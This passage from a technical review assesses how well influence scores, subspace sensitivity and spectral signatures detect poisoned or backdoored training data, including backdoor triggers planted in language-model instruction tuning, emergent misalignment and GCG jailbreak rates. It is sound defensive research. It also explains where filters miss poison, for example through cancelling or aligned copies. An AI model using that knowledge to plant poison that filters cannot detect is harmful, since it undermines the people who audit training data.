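Karthikeyan and Søgaard tested several influence methods on two small handwriting datasets. One had 1,000 training images of the digits 0 and 1. They added a trigger to 100 of the zeros and changed their labels to 1. The other had about 800 images of the letters A and B, and they poisoned it in a similar way. For each dataset they trained 20 models, averaged the influence scores over them and checked whether poisoned images had more influence than clean ones on test images with the trigger.

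Every method passed on the digits, but only two versions of TracIn and the cosine similarity between gradients passed on the letters. Influence functions and plain gradient dot products failed there, as did representer points, a method that uses the network's last layer to split a prediction into contributions from training examples. Passing is weak evidence that a method can filter out poisoned images, because the test compared group averages. Poisoned images can have more influence on average even when many of them rank below clean ones.

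The scores also varied a lot with the random seed. When Karthikeyan and Søgaard changed only the network's starting weights, the influence function's rankings of the digits were practically unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.01. The correlation was 0.04 for true leave-one-out effects and 0.83 for the checkpoint version of TracIn. Averaging over 20 models made most of the methods more consistent but left influence functions at around zero. Representer points gave some of the most stable scores but still missed the poison in the letters.

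*f-INE* (2025) deals with this randomness by treating influence as a hypothesis test. It measures an example's influence by how reliably someone could tell, from the result of a training run, whether the run included that example. Suppose the example raises the probability of a bad output by 0.02 on average, and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.1. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best possible guess from one run is right only about 54% of the time, so the example has almost no detectable influence. If the standard deviation were 0.005, the guess would be right about 98% of the time.

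*f-INE* reports that its test could find poisoned examples that steered a model's opinions in the instruction-tuning data for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Such a test guards against reading too much into one noisy score. But if the other poisoned examples make up for the loss of one, even an exact version of the test would find that the removed example had no influence.

### Looking for influence that collapses

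*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single misclassified test picture and examines how altering the picture changes the influence scores.

1. Pair the picture with the wrong label that the model gave it, and use EK-FAC to estimate the influence of every training example on that prediction.
2. Make several altered versions of the picture, each with a randomly chosen new label and an ordinary image change such as blurring, rotation or a shift in colour.
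3. Calculate the influence of every training example on each altered version, and subtract the original score.
4. Flag the training examples whose influence falls by more than a set amount in nearly all of the versions.

A poisoned example teaches the model to connect the trigger with the attacker's label. Changing the label on the test picture breaks that connection, so the example's influence drops sharply every time. A clean example's influence may also fall for one altered version, but it usually stays about the same or rises for some others, so the method requires a drop for nearly all altered versions.

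Li and colleagues tested this against three attacks. The patch attack puts a small patch in the corner of a picture and changes its label. The frequency attack also changes the label, but hides a faint pattern across the whole picture. Witches' Brew adds a faint pattern, leaves the label correct, and is meant to make the model misclassify one particular test picture. The poison rate was 1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.25% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, although the patch attack needed more poisoned pictures to work. Each cell in the table gives recall, then precision.

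| Attack | Dataset | EK-FAC alone | Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | CIFAR-10 | 67%, 2.8% | 99%, 17.6% |
| Frequency | CIFAR-10 | 100%, 2.9% | 100%, 13.3% |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 17%, 0.8% | 19%, 3.3% |
| Patch | CIFAR-100 | 70%, 3.2% | 97%, 37.3% |
| Frequency | CIFAR-100 | 97%, 0.9% | 100%, 2.9% |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-100 | 47%, 0.4% | 62%, 2.1% |

EK-FAC and Δ-Influence both flag far more clean pictures than poisoned ones. To catch all 500 poisoned pictures in the frequency attack on CIFAR-10, EK-FAC flagged about 17,000 pictures, a third of the training set, and Δ-Influence flagged about 3,800. Retraining without the pictures Δ-Influence flagged did little harm to the classifier's accuracy and brought the attack success rate below 5% in all six cases. With EK-FAC alone, the rate fell below 5% in three.

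Recall can be a poor guide to whether a filter has found the examples that matter. Against the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found less than a fifth of the poisoned pictures, and its AUROC was 0.38, worse than chance. Yet removing the pictures it flagged stopped the attack, while instead removing all the poisoned pictures it missed left the attack success rate at 100%.

Li and colleagues also tested the two kinds of alteration separately. Changing only the label still caught nearly all the poisoned pictures in the patch and frequency attacks, but it flagged more clean ones, and precision for the patch attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 17.6% to 4.0%. Changing only the picture missed much more of the poison, and recall for the frequency attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 26%. Most of the detection therefore comes from changing the label, and changing the picture as well mainly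 reduces false alarms.

On the third dataset, Imagenette, which has larger photographs, a single misclassified picture was enough to find all the poisoned examples in the patch attack with 49% precision, and 99% of those in the frequency attack with 26% precision. Li and colleagues had poisoned 10% of the training set, so even flagging pictures at random would have given 10% precision. Precision for the patch attack was about five times that of random flagging, compared with about thirteen times for the frequency attack on CIFAR-10.

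The method needs no description of the trigger, but someone has to choose its thresholds. Li and colleagues tuned the settings of all the detection methods on a small validation set, balancing detection against false alarms. A defender with no confirmed poisoned examples may have trouble tuning the settings that well.

### Inverting the meaning of a sentence

*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. Li looks for poisoned examples in instruction-tuning data, the pairs of instructions and answers that developers use to train a model to follow requests. In the attack that Li reproduced, the attacker replaces people's names in a text with "James Bond" and labels the text as positive, regardless of its content.

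A clean training review that praises a film and is labelled "positive" should help the model recognise praise in a test review. Putting "Not:" in front of the test review flips its meaning, so the training review's influence should change sign. A poisoned review trains the model to respond to the name "James Bond", which is still in the test review after the change, so the poisoned review's influence should stay about the same. The method therefore scores the training examples before and after the change and flags those whose influence is strong and barely changes.

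The first version used only one change, adding "Sorry, NOT" at the start of a sentence and "!!!" at the end. It flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisoned, a precision of 3.5%. About 2% of the training examples were poisoned, so this was not much better than picking at random. Li had also selected the 100 test sentences with the most trigger words, which a defender couldn't do without knowing the trigger.

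The later version combines six changes, including swapping words for their opposites, turning a statement into a negative question, paraphrasing and reordering clauses. It then flags examples using one of two rules. The variance rule picks those whose influence varies most across these changes, and the voting rule picks those that look suspicious under several of them.

Li tested both on 1,000 film-review sentences, 33 of which (3.3%) were poisoned. The results include F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

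| Rule | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 100% | 66% | 79.5% |
| Voting | 91% | 100% | 95.2% |

The variance rule flagged about 50 sentences, including all 33 poisoned ones. The voting rule flagged about 30, all of them poisoned. When Li set the thresholds using two kinds of change and tested them on a third, the average F1 was 86%.

These are the best scores of any method in this section, but the explanation for them is unclear. The original idea was that a poisoned example's influence stays the same when the sentence changes, but the variance rule flags the examples whose influence changes most. Li explains this by saying that the changes interact with the trigger in different ways, while clean examples follow a consistent pattern. But paraphrasing and reordering clauses normally keep a sentence's meaning and negation reverses it, so the influence of a clean example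 should vary too.

The test was also small, and results elsewhere were weaker. On school maths problems with a poison rate of 1%, a single change put 6 poisoned examples in the top 10 but only 15 in the top 100. On TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the full set of changes needed too much memory, so Li used a simple threshold on the influence scores. The threshold caught all the poison, but with a precision of 5.9% and a poison rate of 5%, it must have flagged about 85% of the data.

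Computing time is another limit. Scoring 1,000 examples under six changes took up to four hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, even for a small language model. At that rate, a million examples would take more than five months.

### Which part of the answer to measure

A language model's bad output can be several sentences long, and only part of it may be wrong. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* tests how much this matters, using Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and 5,000 multiple-choice science questions with written explanations.

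In 500 examples, the prompt contained both a trigger phrase and the words "Review Set", and the answer was wrong. Another 500 contained the same trigger phrase with the words "Practice Set", and had correct answers. A filter that looked only for the trigger phrase would therefore flag as many clean examples as poisoned ones. After training, the model gave the attacker's answer to 81% of prompts that contained both the trigger phrase and "Review Set", and still answered about 94% of other prompts correctly.

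Li and colleagues then ranked the training examples by their influence on four aspects of the response: the loss on the whole response, the loss on the explanation alone, the logit of the attacker's answer, and the margin by which that logit exceeded the others. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the precision averaged over the positions in the list where poisoned examples appear. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the poison rate, here 0.10.

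| Estimator | Response loss | Explanation loss | Answer logit | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Gradient dot product, final model | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| TRAK | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

TracIn's results were mediocre with the response loss, good with the answer margin and very good with the answer logit. With the answer logit, about 420 of the 500 top-ranked examples were poisoned, and TracIn flagged almost none of the harmless examples that contained the trigger phrase. Its results varied much more between seeds with the response loss.

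The difference arises because each poisoned example kept the original question's correct explanation but ended with a wrong letter. The response loss averages over every token, so the one token the attacker changed has little effect on the loss. The explanation loss excludes that token and does no better than chance.

The best measure also depends on what is wrong with the data. In a separate test, Li and colleagues gave some training examples wrong answers and gave others explanations from a different question. The answer logit and answer margin scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding the wrong answers, while the explanation loss scored no more than 0.13. The explanation loss did better at finding the mismatched explanations. The gradient dot product, for example, scored 0.60 with the explanation loss and 0.24 with the answer margin.

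Even with the right measure, the gradient dot product and TRAK did poorly in the backdoor test. This is probably because a model that has already learned the backdoor fits the poisoned examples well, so their gradients are small. TracIn also uses earlier checkpoints, from when the model was still learning those examples.

The pattern held on two other models, though less strongly on one. With TracIn, switching from the response loss to the answer logit raised the score from 0.25 to 0.86 on Gemma-2-9B and from 0.12 to 0.46 on Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama model had learned the backdoor less well, with an attack success rate of 49%. On that model, searching for training examples with similar internal representations scored 0.63, better than TracIn. On Qwen, the same search flagged 21% of the harmless examples with the trigger phrase, twice as many as random picking would.

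### Safety problems that nobody planted

Influence scores can also trace bad behaviour to data that no attacker tampered with. Reddy and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in other areas. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

The AUROC of 0.865 given earlier comes from this work. Reddy and colleagues collected harmful answers from two such models and checked whether the gradients of insecure code resembled those of the harmful answers more than the gradients of secure code did. The AUROC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. These results show a connection between the insecure code and the harmful answers, but a filter with an AUROC of 0.604 would work poorly.

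They then applied the method to Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, using 43,469 unsafe responses as the query. To reduce the computation, they ignored curvature and used only the gradients from the last four blocks of layers of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Scoring took about an hour on eight H100 processors. They removed the 20% of examples (about 188,000) whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe responses, and trained three other small models on the rest.

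To measure safety, they attacked the models with GCG, a method that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The table shows how often the attack succeeded. The middle column is for models trained after another language model had removed the 20% of examples it rated least safe.

| Model | All data | Filtered by a language model | Filtered by gradients |
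|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The gradient filter reduced the attack success rate by 7 to 11 percentage points, while the language model's filter barely changed it. This difference supports the idea that gradients contain information a reader would miss. Scores on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics mostly stayed about the same. However, most of the attacks that worked before filtering would still work afterwards, and removing a fifth of the data is a crude way to get this improvement.

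Nobody knows which of the 939,343 examples weaken safety, so the filter's recall and precision can't be measured. Failed attempts to run code, arithmetic word problems and simple requests to write a function were relatively common among the removed examples. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct examples might teach a model to comply immediately, but they haven't tested this.

Plain gradient similarity worked here even though it predicted the effects of retraining poorly in the Wikipedia experiment. It probably helped that the query covered tens of thousands of unsafe responses instead of a single text, and that the filter only had to identify roughly which fifth of the data to remove.

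### What the successful filters had in common

The filters that found poison reliably used a query that captured the bad behaviour. When *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* changed the prompt or the target answer so that it no longer matched the backdoor, no measure scored above 0.31, and most were close to chance. A defender who suspects a backdoor but has never seen it triggered would be in roughly that position.

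Searching for poison from a known poisoned training example is less reliable than searching from a bad output. In the *Δ-Influence* experiments with the Witches' Brew attack, this approach found 84% of the poison on CIFAR-100 but only 8% on CIFAR-10, where the attack still worked every time after retraining. Li and colleagues argue that poisoned examples depend on one another less than the bad output depends on all of them together.

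Most of the successful filters also combined several comparisons. Δ-Influence requires a drop in influence for nearly all of the altered pictures, the semantic-inversion test uses six changes to a sentence, and TracIn adds up scores from several checkpoints. Using more bad outputs also helps. On Imagenette, using ten misclassified pictures instead of one raised the precision of Δ-Influence in the patch attack from 49% to 67%. The precision of plain EK-FAC scores rose from 22% to 49% when Li and colleagues kept only the training pictures that scored high for nearly all ten.

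The tests of Δ-Influence, semantic inversion and TracIn used datasets of at most 50,000 training examples, with at least 0.25% of them poisoned, and often between 1% and 10%. In the CIFAR-10 test by Lin and colleagues, only 0.04% of the examples were poisoned, and influence functions put only 2 of the 20 poisoned pictures in the top 190. Lin and colleagues' own method, which trains on random subsets, also worked on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, 100 of them poisoned, with 100% precision and 78% recall. In that test, though, it scored about 5,000 groups of photographs, sorted by web address, instead of single photographs.

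## What does subspace sensitivity measure, and which examples does it miss?

Subspace sensitivity measures how far the main directions of the training data would turn if one example were removed. The influence filters that found poison most reliably started from a bad output, but subspace sensitivity needs only the training examples, without a query or labels. Some very extreme examples score zero, and a high score doesn't mean that an example is harmful.

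### From a cloud of points to a score

Write each example as a list of p numbers x_i, such as measurements or the features that a neural network computes from a document. If n examples have the average m, their covariance matrix is

S = (1/n) Σ_i (x_i − m)(x_i − m)ᵀ

For a unit vector v, vᵀSv is the variance of the data along v. The eigenvectors of S are p perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue λ is the variance along it. (In the formulas for influence functions, λ stood for damping.) Principal component analysis keeps the K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The subspace is the set of all linear combinations of these K eigenvectors.

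Many sets of directions span the same subspace, just as a sheet of paper stays in the same plane when someone spins it on a table. Comparing eigenvectors one at a time would pick up this harmless spinning, so statisticians compare projections instead. If the columns of V are the kept eigenvectors, the projection P = VVᵀ sends every point to the nearest point in the subspace. Let P′ be the projection after one example's weight has changed. The overlap between the two subspaces is

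overlap = (1/K) trace(PP′)

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. With one kept direction, it is the squared cosine of the angle between the old direction and the new one, so 1 minus the overlap is the squared sine.

Now shift a small share ε of the total weight onto one example x. To first order, the covariance matrix becomes S + ε[(x − m)(x − m)ᵀ − S]. Let y_j be the example's coordinate along eigenvector j, measured from the average. The extra weight creates a covariance of ε y_j y_r between a kept direction j and a dropped direction r, which previously had none, and this tilts j towards r by an angle of about

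ε y_j y_r / (λ_j − λ_r)

Squaring these tilts, adding them over the dropped directions and averaging over the kept ones gives 1 minus the overlap. Dividing by ε² leaves a score that depends only on the example's position and the eigenvalues. Prendergast (2008), in *A note on sensitivity of principal component subspaces*, derived it in this form:

score = (1/K) Σ_j Σ_r y_j² y_r² / (λ_j − λ_r)²

with j running over the kept directions and r over the dropped ones. Deleting the example corresponds to ε = −1/(n − 1), so the sine of the resulting turn is about √score / (n − 1).

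Jacques Bénasséni had introduced a closely related measure in 1990. He noted that the overlap barely responds to small changes, because it falls with the square of the turn. A turn with a sine of 0.003 lowers the overlap by only 0.000009. He therefore averaged the sines without squaring them, which leads to the score

(1/K) Σ_j √( Σ_r y_j² y_r² / (λ_j − λ_r)² )

When only one direction is kept, this is the square root of Prendergast's score. *Sensitivity of principal component subspaces* (Bénasséni, 2014) points out that in 1990 Castaño-Tostado and Tanaka had already published an approach similar to Prendergast's.

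### Which points turn the subspace

Suppose a two-dimensional dataset has its mean at the origin, with a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically. If we keep only the horizontal direction, a point's score is its squared horizontal coordinate times its squared vertical coordinate, divided by (4 − 1)² = 9. The point (3, 3) scores 9 × 9 / 9 = 9.

| Point | Distance from average | Score | Sine of turn, n = 1,000 | Sine of turn, n = 100,000 |
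|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.2 | 0.44 | 0.0007 | 0.000007 |
| (3, 3) | 4.2 | 9 | 0.003 | 0.00003 |
| (6, 6) | 8.5 | 144 | 0.012 | 0.00012 |
| (6, 0) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 6) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The points (6, 0) and (0, 6) are both further from the average than (3, 3), but removing either one doesn't turn the subspace. A point on the horizontal axis lengthens the cloud and a point on the vertical axis widens it, but neither tilts it. An ordinary outlier detector would probably flag (0, 6), because it is six standard deviations from the average in the vertical direction. In general, an extreme point has no first-order effect on the subspace if it lies within the subspace or perpendicular to it.

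For a given distance, the most sensitive position is halfway between the two axes. Moving a point along that diagonal from (3, 3) to (6, 6) doubles its distance, quadruples the turn and multiplies the score by 16. Prendergast and Smith (2007), in *Sensitivity of principal Hessian direction analysis*, found the same mismatch between distance and influence in a related method, and warned that influential observations can be hard to spot among otherwise typical data.

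The score of (3, 3) is 9 whether the dataset has 1,000 examples or 100,000, because Prendergast's formula divides out the example's share of the weight. The turn shrinks as 1/n, from about 0.17 degrees to 0.0017 degrees. Sorting by score therefore gives the same order at either size, but a larger dataset has more clean points near the top. If the clean data follow a normal distribution, about 0.4% of them score 9 or more, which is about 4 clean points in a dataset of 1,000 and about 370 in a dataset of 100,000.

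### The eigengap

The eigengap is the difference between the eigenvalues of the kept and dropped directions, which is 3 in the example. If the vertical variance were 3 instead of 1, the eigengap would be 1, the score of (3, 3) would rise from 9 to 81, and removing the point from 1,000 examples would turn the subspace by an angle whose sine is 0.009 (about 0.5 degrees). With a vertical variance of 3.9, the score would be 8,100 and the subspace would turn about 5 degrees. The score rises even though the point stays the same, because a nearly round cloud has almost equal variance in every direction, so removing one point can turn the subspace much further.

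Prendergast requires every kept eigenvalue to differ from every dropped one, because the formula fails when they are equal. The formula still works when eigenvalues tie within either group. This is an advantage over measuring the influence on individual eigenvectors, which has no known formula when eigenvalues tie.

In two dimensions, a small eigengap multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. With many directions, the pair with the smallest gap can dominate the sum, and the ranking then depends mostly on the examples' coordinates along those two directions. Changing K, the number of directions kept, by one changes which pairs enter the sum. A defender who filters by the score would therefore have to choose K carefully, because a slightly different K might produce a quite different list of suspects.

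### When the first-order score fails

In the earlier example of 98 points on a line and one high above them, deleting the high point turned the leading direction by 90 degrees. But the high point's first-order score is zero, because it lies exactly along the vertical leading direction. Deleting it removes so much vertical variance that the horizontal direction becomes the leading one, and a derivative based on a tiny change in weight can't capture that switch.

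A single example can cause such a swap only if it contributes more variance than the eigengap. In the dataset with variances of 4 and 1, a point on the horizontal axis would have to lie about 55 units from the average at n = 1,000 and about 550 units at n = 100,000. A defender could find such points with a simple check on size. The swap is mainly a danger in small datasets and where the eigengap is narrow.

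### A limit on how far one example can turn a subspace

Zhang and Zhou (2022), in *Leave-One-Out Singular Subspace Perturbation Analysis for Spectral Clustering*, proved an upper limit on the turn that doesn't rely on an infinitesimal change. Put the other n − 1 examples in the columns of a matrix Y. The singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … of Y measure the spread along its main directions u_1, u_2, …, and for data centred on zero, σ_i² is the number of examples times the variance along u_i. Let P be the projection onto the first K directions, and let P̂ be the same projection after adding one more example y. Define

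ρ = (σ_K − σ_{K+1}) / ‖(I − P)y‖

The numerator is the gap in spread between the last kept direction and the first dropped one. The denominator is the length of the part of y that lies outside the subspace. If ρ is greater than 2, then

‖P̂ − P‖_F ≤ (4√2 / ρ) √( Σ_{i=1}^{K} (u_iᵀy / σ_i)² )

The left side is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of P̂ − P. With one kept direction, it equals √2 times the sine of the angle that direction turns. The right side, like the first-order score, multiplies a term for the part of y outside the subspace by a term for the part inside it. If y has no part inside the subspace and ρ is above 2, the limit is zero.

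The condition on ρ rules out swaps. With the high point at a height of 10, the gap is √98, or about 9.9, so ρ is about 1 and the theorem doesn't apply. At a height of 3, ρ is 3.3 and the limit is zero, which is correct because that point doesn't change the leading direction. Zhang and Zhou also give a weaker condition, σ_K² − σ_{K+1}² > ‖(I − P)y‖², with a more complicated limit. The theorem doesn't require the data to be random, so it would also cover an example that an attacker designed.

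In Zhang and Zhou's rank-one example, the theorem's limit is about four times the true value when s is small. Every column of Y is the same list of p ones, and the added example is that list plus s·w, where w is a perpendicular direction of length 1. The theorem limits the left side to 4√2 s / ((n − 1)√p), while the true value for small s is about √2 s / (n√p). With p = 100, s = 10 and n = 1,001, the limit is 0.0057 and the true value is 0.0014. Wedin's theorem, a classical result for general changes to a matrix, gives a limit of 0.089. That limit shrinks only as 1/√n, so multiplying the number of examples by 100 divides it by about 10, but divides both the true value and Zhang and Zhou's limit by about 100.

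The limit is looser for other data. For the point (3, 3) among 1,000 examples, it is about six times the true value. Zhang and Zhou wanted the result to analyse a clustering method, and they do not establish how tight the limit is in general.

### Accuracy on real data

Calculating the exact turn for every example requires recomputing the eigenvectors after each deletion, while the first-order score needs only one eigenvector calculation for the whole dataset. Prendergast compared the two on 62 tissue samples from a study of colon tumours, each with measurements for 2,000 genes. The exact calculation took about 49 minutes and the approximation less than 30 seconds. Their rank correlation was 0.993 when two directions were kept, and it stayed above 0.9 for every choice of up to 15 directions. LoRIF's correlation for leave-one-out effects in GPT-2 small was much lower, at 0.40. Principal component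 analysis is far simpler than training a network, and for fixed features its result doesn't depend on a random seed.

Bénasséni and Mom (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Approximations for Perturbation Analysis of Principal Components*, measured the turns directly on a classic dataset of 20 soil samples with four measurements each. Deleting sample 4 turned the leading direction the most, by 2.85 degrees, and the first-order estimate of the new direction was off by only 0.28 degrees. Deleting sample 6 lowered the leading eigenvalue slightly more than deleting sample 4 did, but turned the direction by only about 0.2 degrees. Sample 6 therefore seems to be close to a real case of the point (6, 0), since it greatly affects the length of the cloud but barely affects its tilt.

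The four eigenvalues were about 82.3, 6.7, 0.4 and 0.2, so the leading direction's eigenvalue was well above the next. The estimates were less accurate for the second direction, with errors of up to about 1.1 degrees. Bénasséni and Mom also found it harder to guarantee an estimate's accuracy when eigenvalues are close together. Both datasets are tiny by machine learning standards, and neither contained any known poisoned examples.

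### Several examples at once

When someone deletes a group of r examples, the first-order turn depends on the average of the products y_j y_r over the group, multiplied by the number deleted over the number remaining. To avoid confusion between the group size and the dropped direction, call the group size g. In the two-dimensional example, the sine of the turn is then about

(g / (n − g)) × (average of horizontal × vertical coordinate) / 3

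If the 100,000 examples include 250 copies of (3, 3), deleting one copy turns the subspace by 0.00003, but deleting all 250 turns it by about 0.0075. Here individual scores at least point to the right examples.

These scores can also mislead when examples cancel each other's effects. The points (3, 3) and (3, −3) each score 9, but they tilt the subspace in opposite directions, so deleting both has no first-order effect. Similarly, deleting soil sample 2 alone turned the leading direction by an angle with sine 0.012, while deleting samples 2 and 8 together turned it by an angle with sine only 0.009. A backdoor in images could produce the same cancellation. Suppose the horizontal direction captures ordinary variation between pictures and the vertical one captures the presence of a sticker. If half of the poisoned pictures are at (2, 3) and half at (−2, 3), each scores 4, but removing them all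 would barely tilt the subspace.

Subspace sensitivity can miss identical poisoned examples at any poison rate. Suppose the clean data have variances of 4 and 1, and an attacker adds copies of (0, 6). The copies increase the vertical variance until, at a poison rate of one in twelve, the vertical direction becomes the leading one. The copies lie wholly outside the subspace below that rate and wholly inside it above, so each copy scores zero in both cases. Real poisoned documents would rarely align so exactly, since those of Souly and colleagues contained ordinary text as well as the trigger and gibberish. The measure is most likely to miss poison that adds a pattern of its own and otherwise looks average.

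### Influence on a subspace and influence on a prediction

Unlike an influence function, subspace sensitivity needs no query, so a defender who suspects a backdoor can use it without knowing the trigger. It also doesn't need a model that has already learned the backdoor.

The subspace score doesn't measure whether an example is harmful. Influence on a query's loss can be positive or negative, but the subspace score is a sum of squares, so it gives only a magnitude. If a few faulty measurements have tilted the data, an accurate measurement that corrects the tilt can score as high as another faulty one. A picture of a rare dog breed could also turn the subspace more than a poisoned cat picture does.

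Labels don't enter the covariance matrix either. If the features are fixed, changing a picture's label from "cat" to "dog" doesn't change its score, so the basic method can't detect label errors. Labels could matter indirectly if a network trained on them supplied the features, or if the defender analysed each class separately. Prendergast and Smith also studied principal Hessian directions, a method that looks for the feature directions that matter for predicting a response. In that method, the response affects the score, and Prendergast shows that an extreme response can have an unlimited influence on the directions.

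A different leave-one-out measure catches some of the points that subspace sensitivity misses. In *Subspace clustering of high-dimensional data*, McWilliams and Montana (2012) remove an example, find the subspace from the remaining data, and measure how far the example lies from it. This resembles self-influence, with reconstruction error in place of the model's loss. The point (0, 6) has an error of 6 and (3, 3) has an error of about 3, but (6, 0) still has an error of zero. With one kept direction, their shortcut for computing this error is to divide the ordinary error by 1 − h, where h is the example's share of the squared spread along that direction, which is the same correction for leverage as in linear regression. They derive a measure of influence from these errors and use it to sort data into clusters, because a point with a large influence on one cluster's subspace may belong to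 another cluster.

### Has anyone used it to find poison?

No published study appears to have tested deletion-based subspace sensitivity as a filter for poisoned examples in a large corpus, so its recall and precision on that task are unknown. The case for using it rests on its formula and on results from small statistical datasets.

Several methods come close to measuring subspace sensitivity. *PiDAn* (2022) assumes that a network's representations of clean and poisoned examples lie roughly on different subspaces, and weights each example to separate the two groups. It doesn't measure what happens when an example is removed. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) looks for examples that lie far along the leading direction of the features, whether or not those examples change that direction. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025)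 tests a trained model for a backdoor without access to the training set, so it can't identify the examples responsible.

The most similar work is *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026), which duplicates unusual examples to increase their weight. It picks examples at random, favouring those that an outlier detector rates as most anomalous, and measures how much a low-dimensional picture of the data changes. It is meant to compare dimensionality reduction methods, and it duplicates a whole batch at once, so it doesn't score individual examples. Choosing examples by how anomalous they are would also duplicate some points like (0, 6), which have no first-order effect on a principal subspace.

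For a proper test, choosing the features is harder than computing the scores. The features must give a poisoned document a part inside the subspace and a part outside it, and they have to be chosen without knowing what the trigger looks like. Once the features are available, one pass over the data gives the covariance matrix and a second gives every example's score, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

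## How do filters based on directions in features or gradients find poison?

A filter can find the leading directions once and score every example by where it lies relative to them. This takes less computation than deleting each example to see how far the directions turn, and it also catches a point like (6, 0), which lies far out along the leading direction without turning it. Unlike subspace sensitivity, such filters have been tested against real backdoors, with results ranging from nearly perfect to little better than chance.

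### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry describe a filter for image classifiers. The defender assumes an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples and then follows these steps:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take all the examples with one label, and record the features that one of the network's later layers computes for each.
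3. Subtract the average features m of that class from each example's features x_i.
4. Find the direction v along which the centred features vary most, which is the top singular vector of the table that lists them.
5. Score each example by its squared coordinate along that direction, ((x_i − m)ᵀv)².
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed limit.
7. Do the same for every other label, and train a new network on what remains.

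The method depends on features the network has learned. On raw pixels, the poison didn't stand out enough for the filter to find it. Because the trigger predicts the attacker's label so well, training strengthens the trigger's effect on the features, which separates the poisoned pictures from the clean ones in the same class.

To see why this group creates a new leading direction, let ε be the share of the class that is poisoned and Δ the difference between the average clean features and the average poisoned ones. If the clean examples have the covariance matrix Σ_D and the poisoned ones Σ_W, the covariance of the whole class is

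Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms average the spread within each group. The third comes from the gap between the groups and adds variance only along Δ.

Suppose each group has a variance of 1 in every direction, 5% of the class is poisoned, and the two averages are 12 units apart. The gap adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 144, or about 6.8, to the variance along the line between the averages, bringing it to about 7.8. The variance in every perpendicular direction is still 1, so the leading direction runs from the clean average to the poisoned one. The average of the whole class is only 0.6 units from the clean average but 11.4 from the poisoned one, so a typical poisoned example scores about 130 and a typical clean one about 1.

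### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues prove that the filter works if the gap is large enough. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Some threshold then has fewer than a share ε of the clean examples above it and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned ones below it. In the example, the squared gap of 144 is large enough because the right side is 120. At a poison rate of 1%, the squared gap would have to reach 600. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee allows about as many clean examples as poisoned ones above the threshold, because 5% of a large clean group can be as large as the whole poisoned group.

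The 6 comes from two steps. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share ε of any group lies more than σ/√ε from its own average in a given direction. For a threshold to fit between the groups, their averages must be roughly twice that far apart along v, which means a squared distance of about 4σ²/ε. The direction v doesn't line up perfectly with Δ, but the proof shows that it captures at least two thirds of the squared gap, so a total squared gap of about 6σ²/ε is enough. A version for finite samples uses 10 instead. Tran and colleagues describe the constants as somewhat arbitrary and did not try to reduce them.

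Their measurements suggest that the condition is stricter than necessary. In one experiment, they added 500 pictures of cars, labelled "cat", to the 5,000 cat pictures in CIFAR-10. Their published figures imply a squared gap of about 6,500, while the condition would require about 13,700. The poison still left a clear trace. The largest singular value, which measures the spread along the leading direction, rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031.

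The filter found most of the poison in the CIFAR-10 tests. On the main network, a ResNet, it missed at most 7 of 500 poisoned pictures added to a class. With 250, it usually missed none or a few, but 57 in the worst case. On a second type of network, a VGG, it missed 23 of 500 in one test. Merging cats and dogs into a class of "pets", which made the clean pictures more varied, did little harm.

High recall came with low precision, partly because the filter has to search every class. If it removes 750 pictures from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes to find 500 poisoned ones, at most 6.7% of the removed pictures are poisoned.

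A different attack, from *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), defeated the filter because its poisoned pictures lie close to the clean ones in the network's features, leaving little gap to detect. The filter flagged 135 pictures in a class with 100 poisoned ones. It found no poisoned pictures for most pairs of classes and nearly half for only one pair, even though it had to search just the class that contained them.

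### Estimating the clean variation first

Spectral signatures can also fail when features vary more among clean examples in some other direction than they do across the whole dataset in the direction that separates poisoned examples from clean ones. Suppose the clean features in the earlier example have a variance of 100 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the poisoned group again lies 12 units higher. The gap raises the vertical variance to about 7.8, still far below 100. The leading direction is therefore horizontal, and the poisoned examples don't stand out along it because their horizontal coordinates are ordinary.

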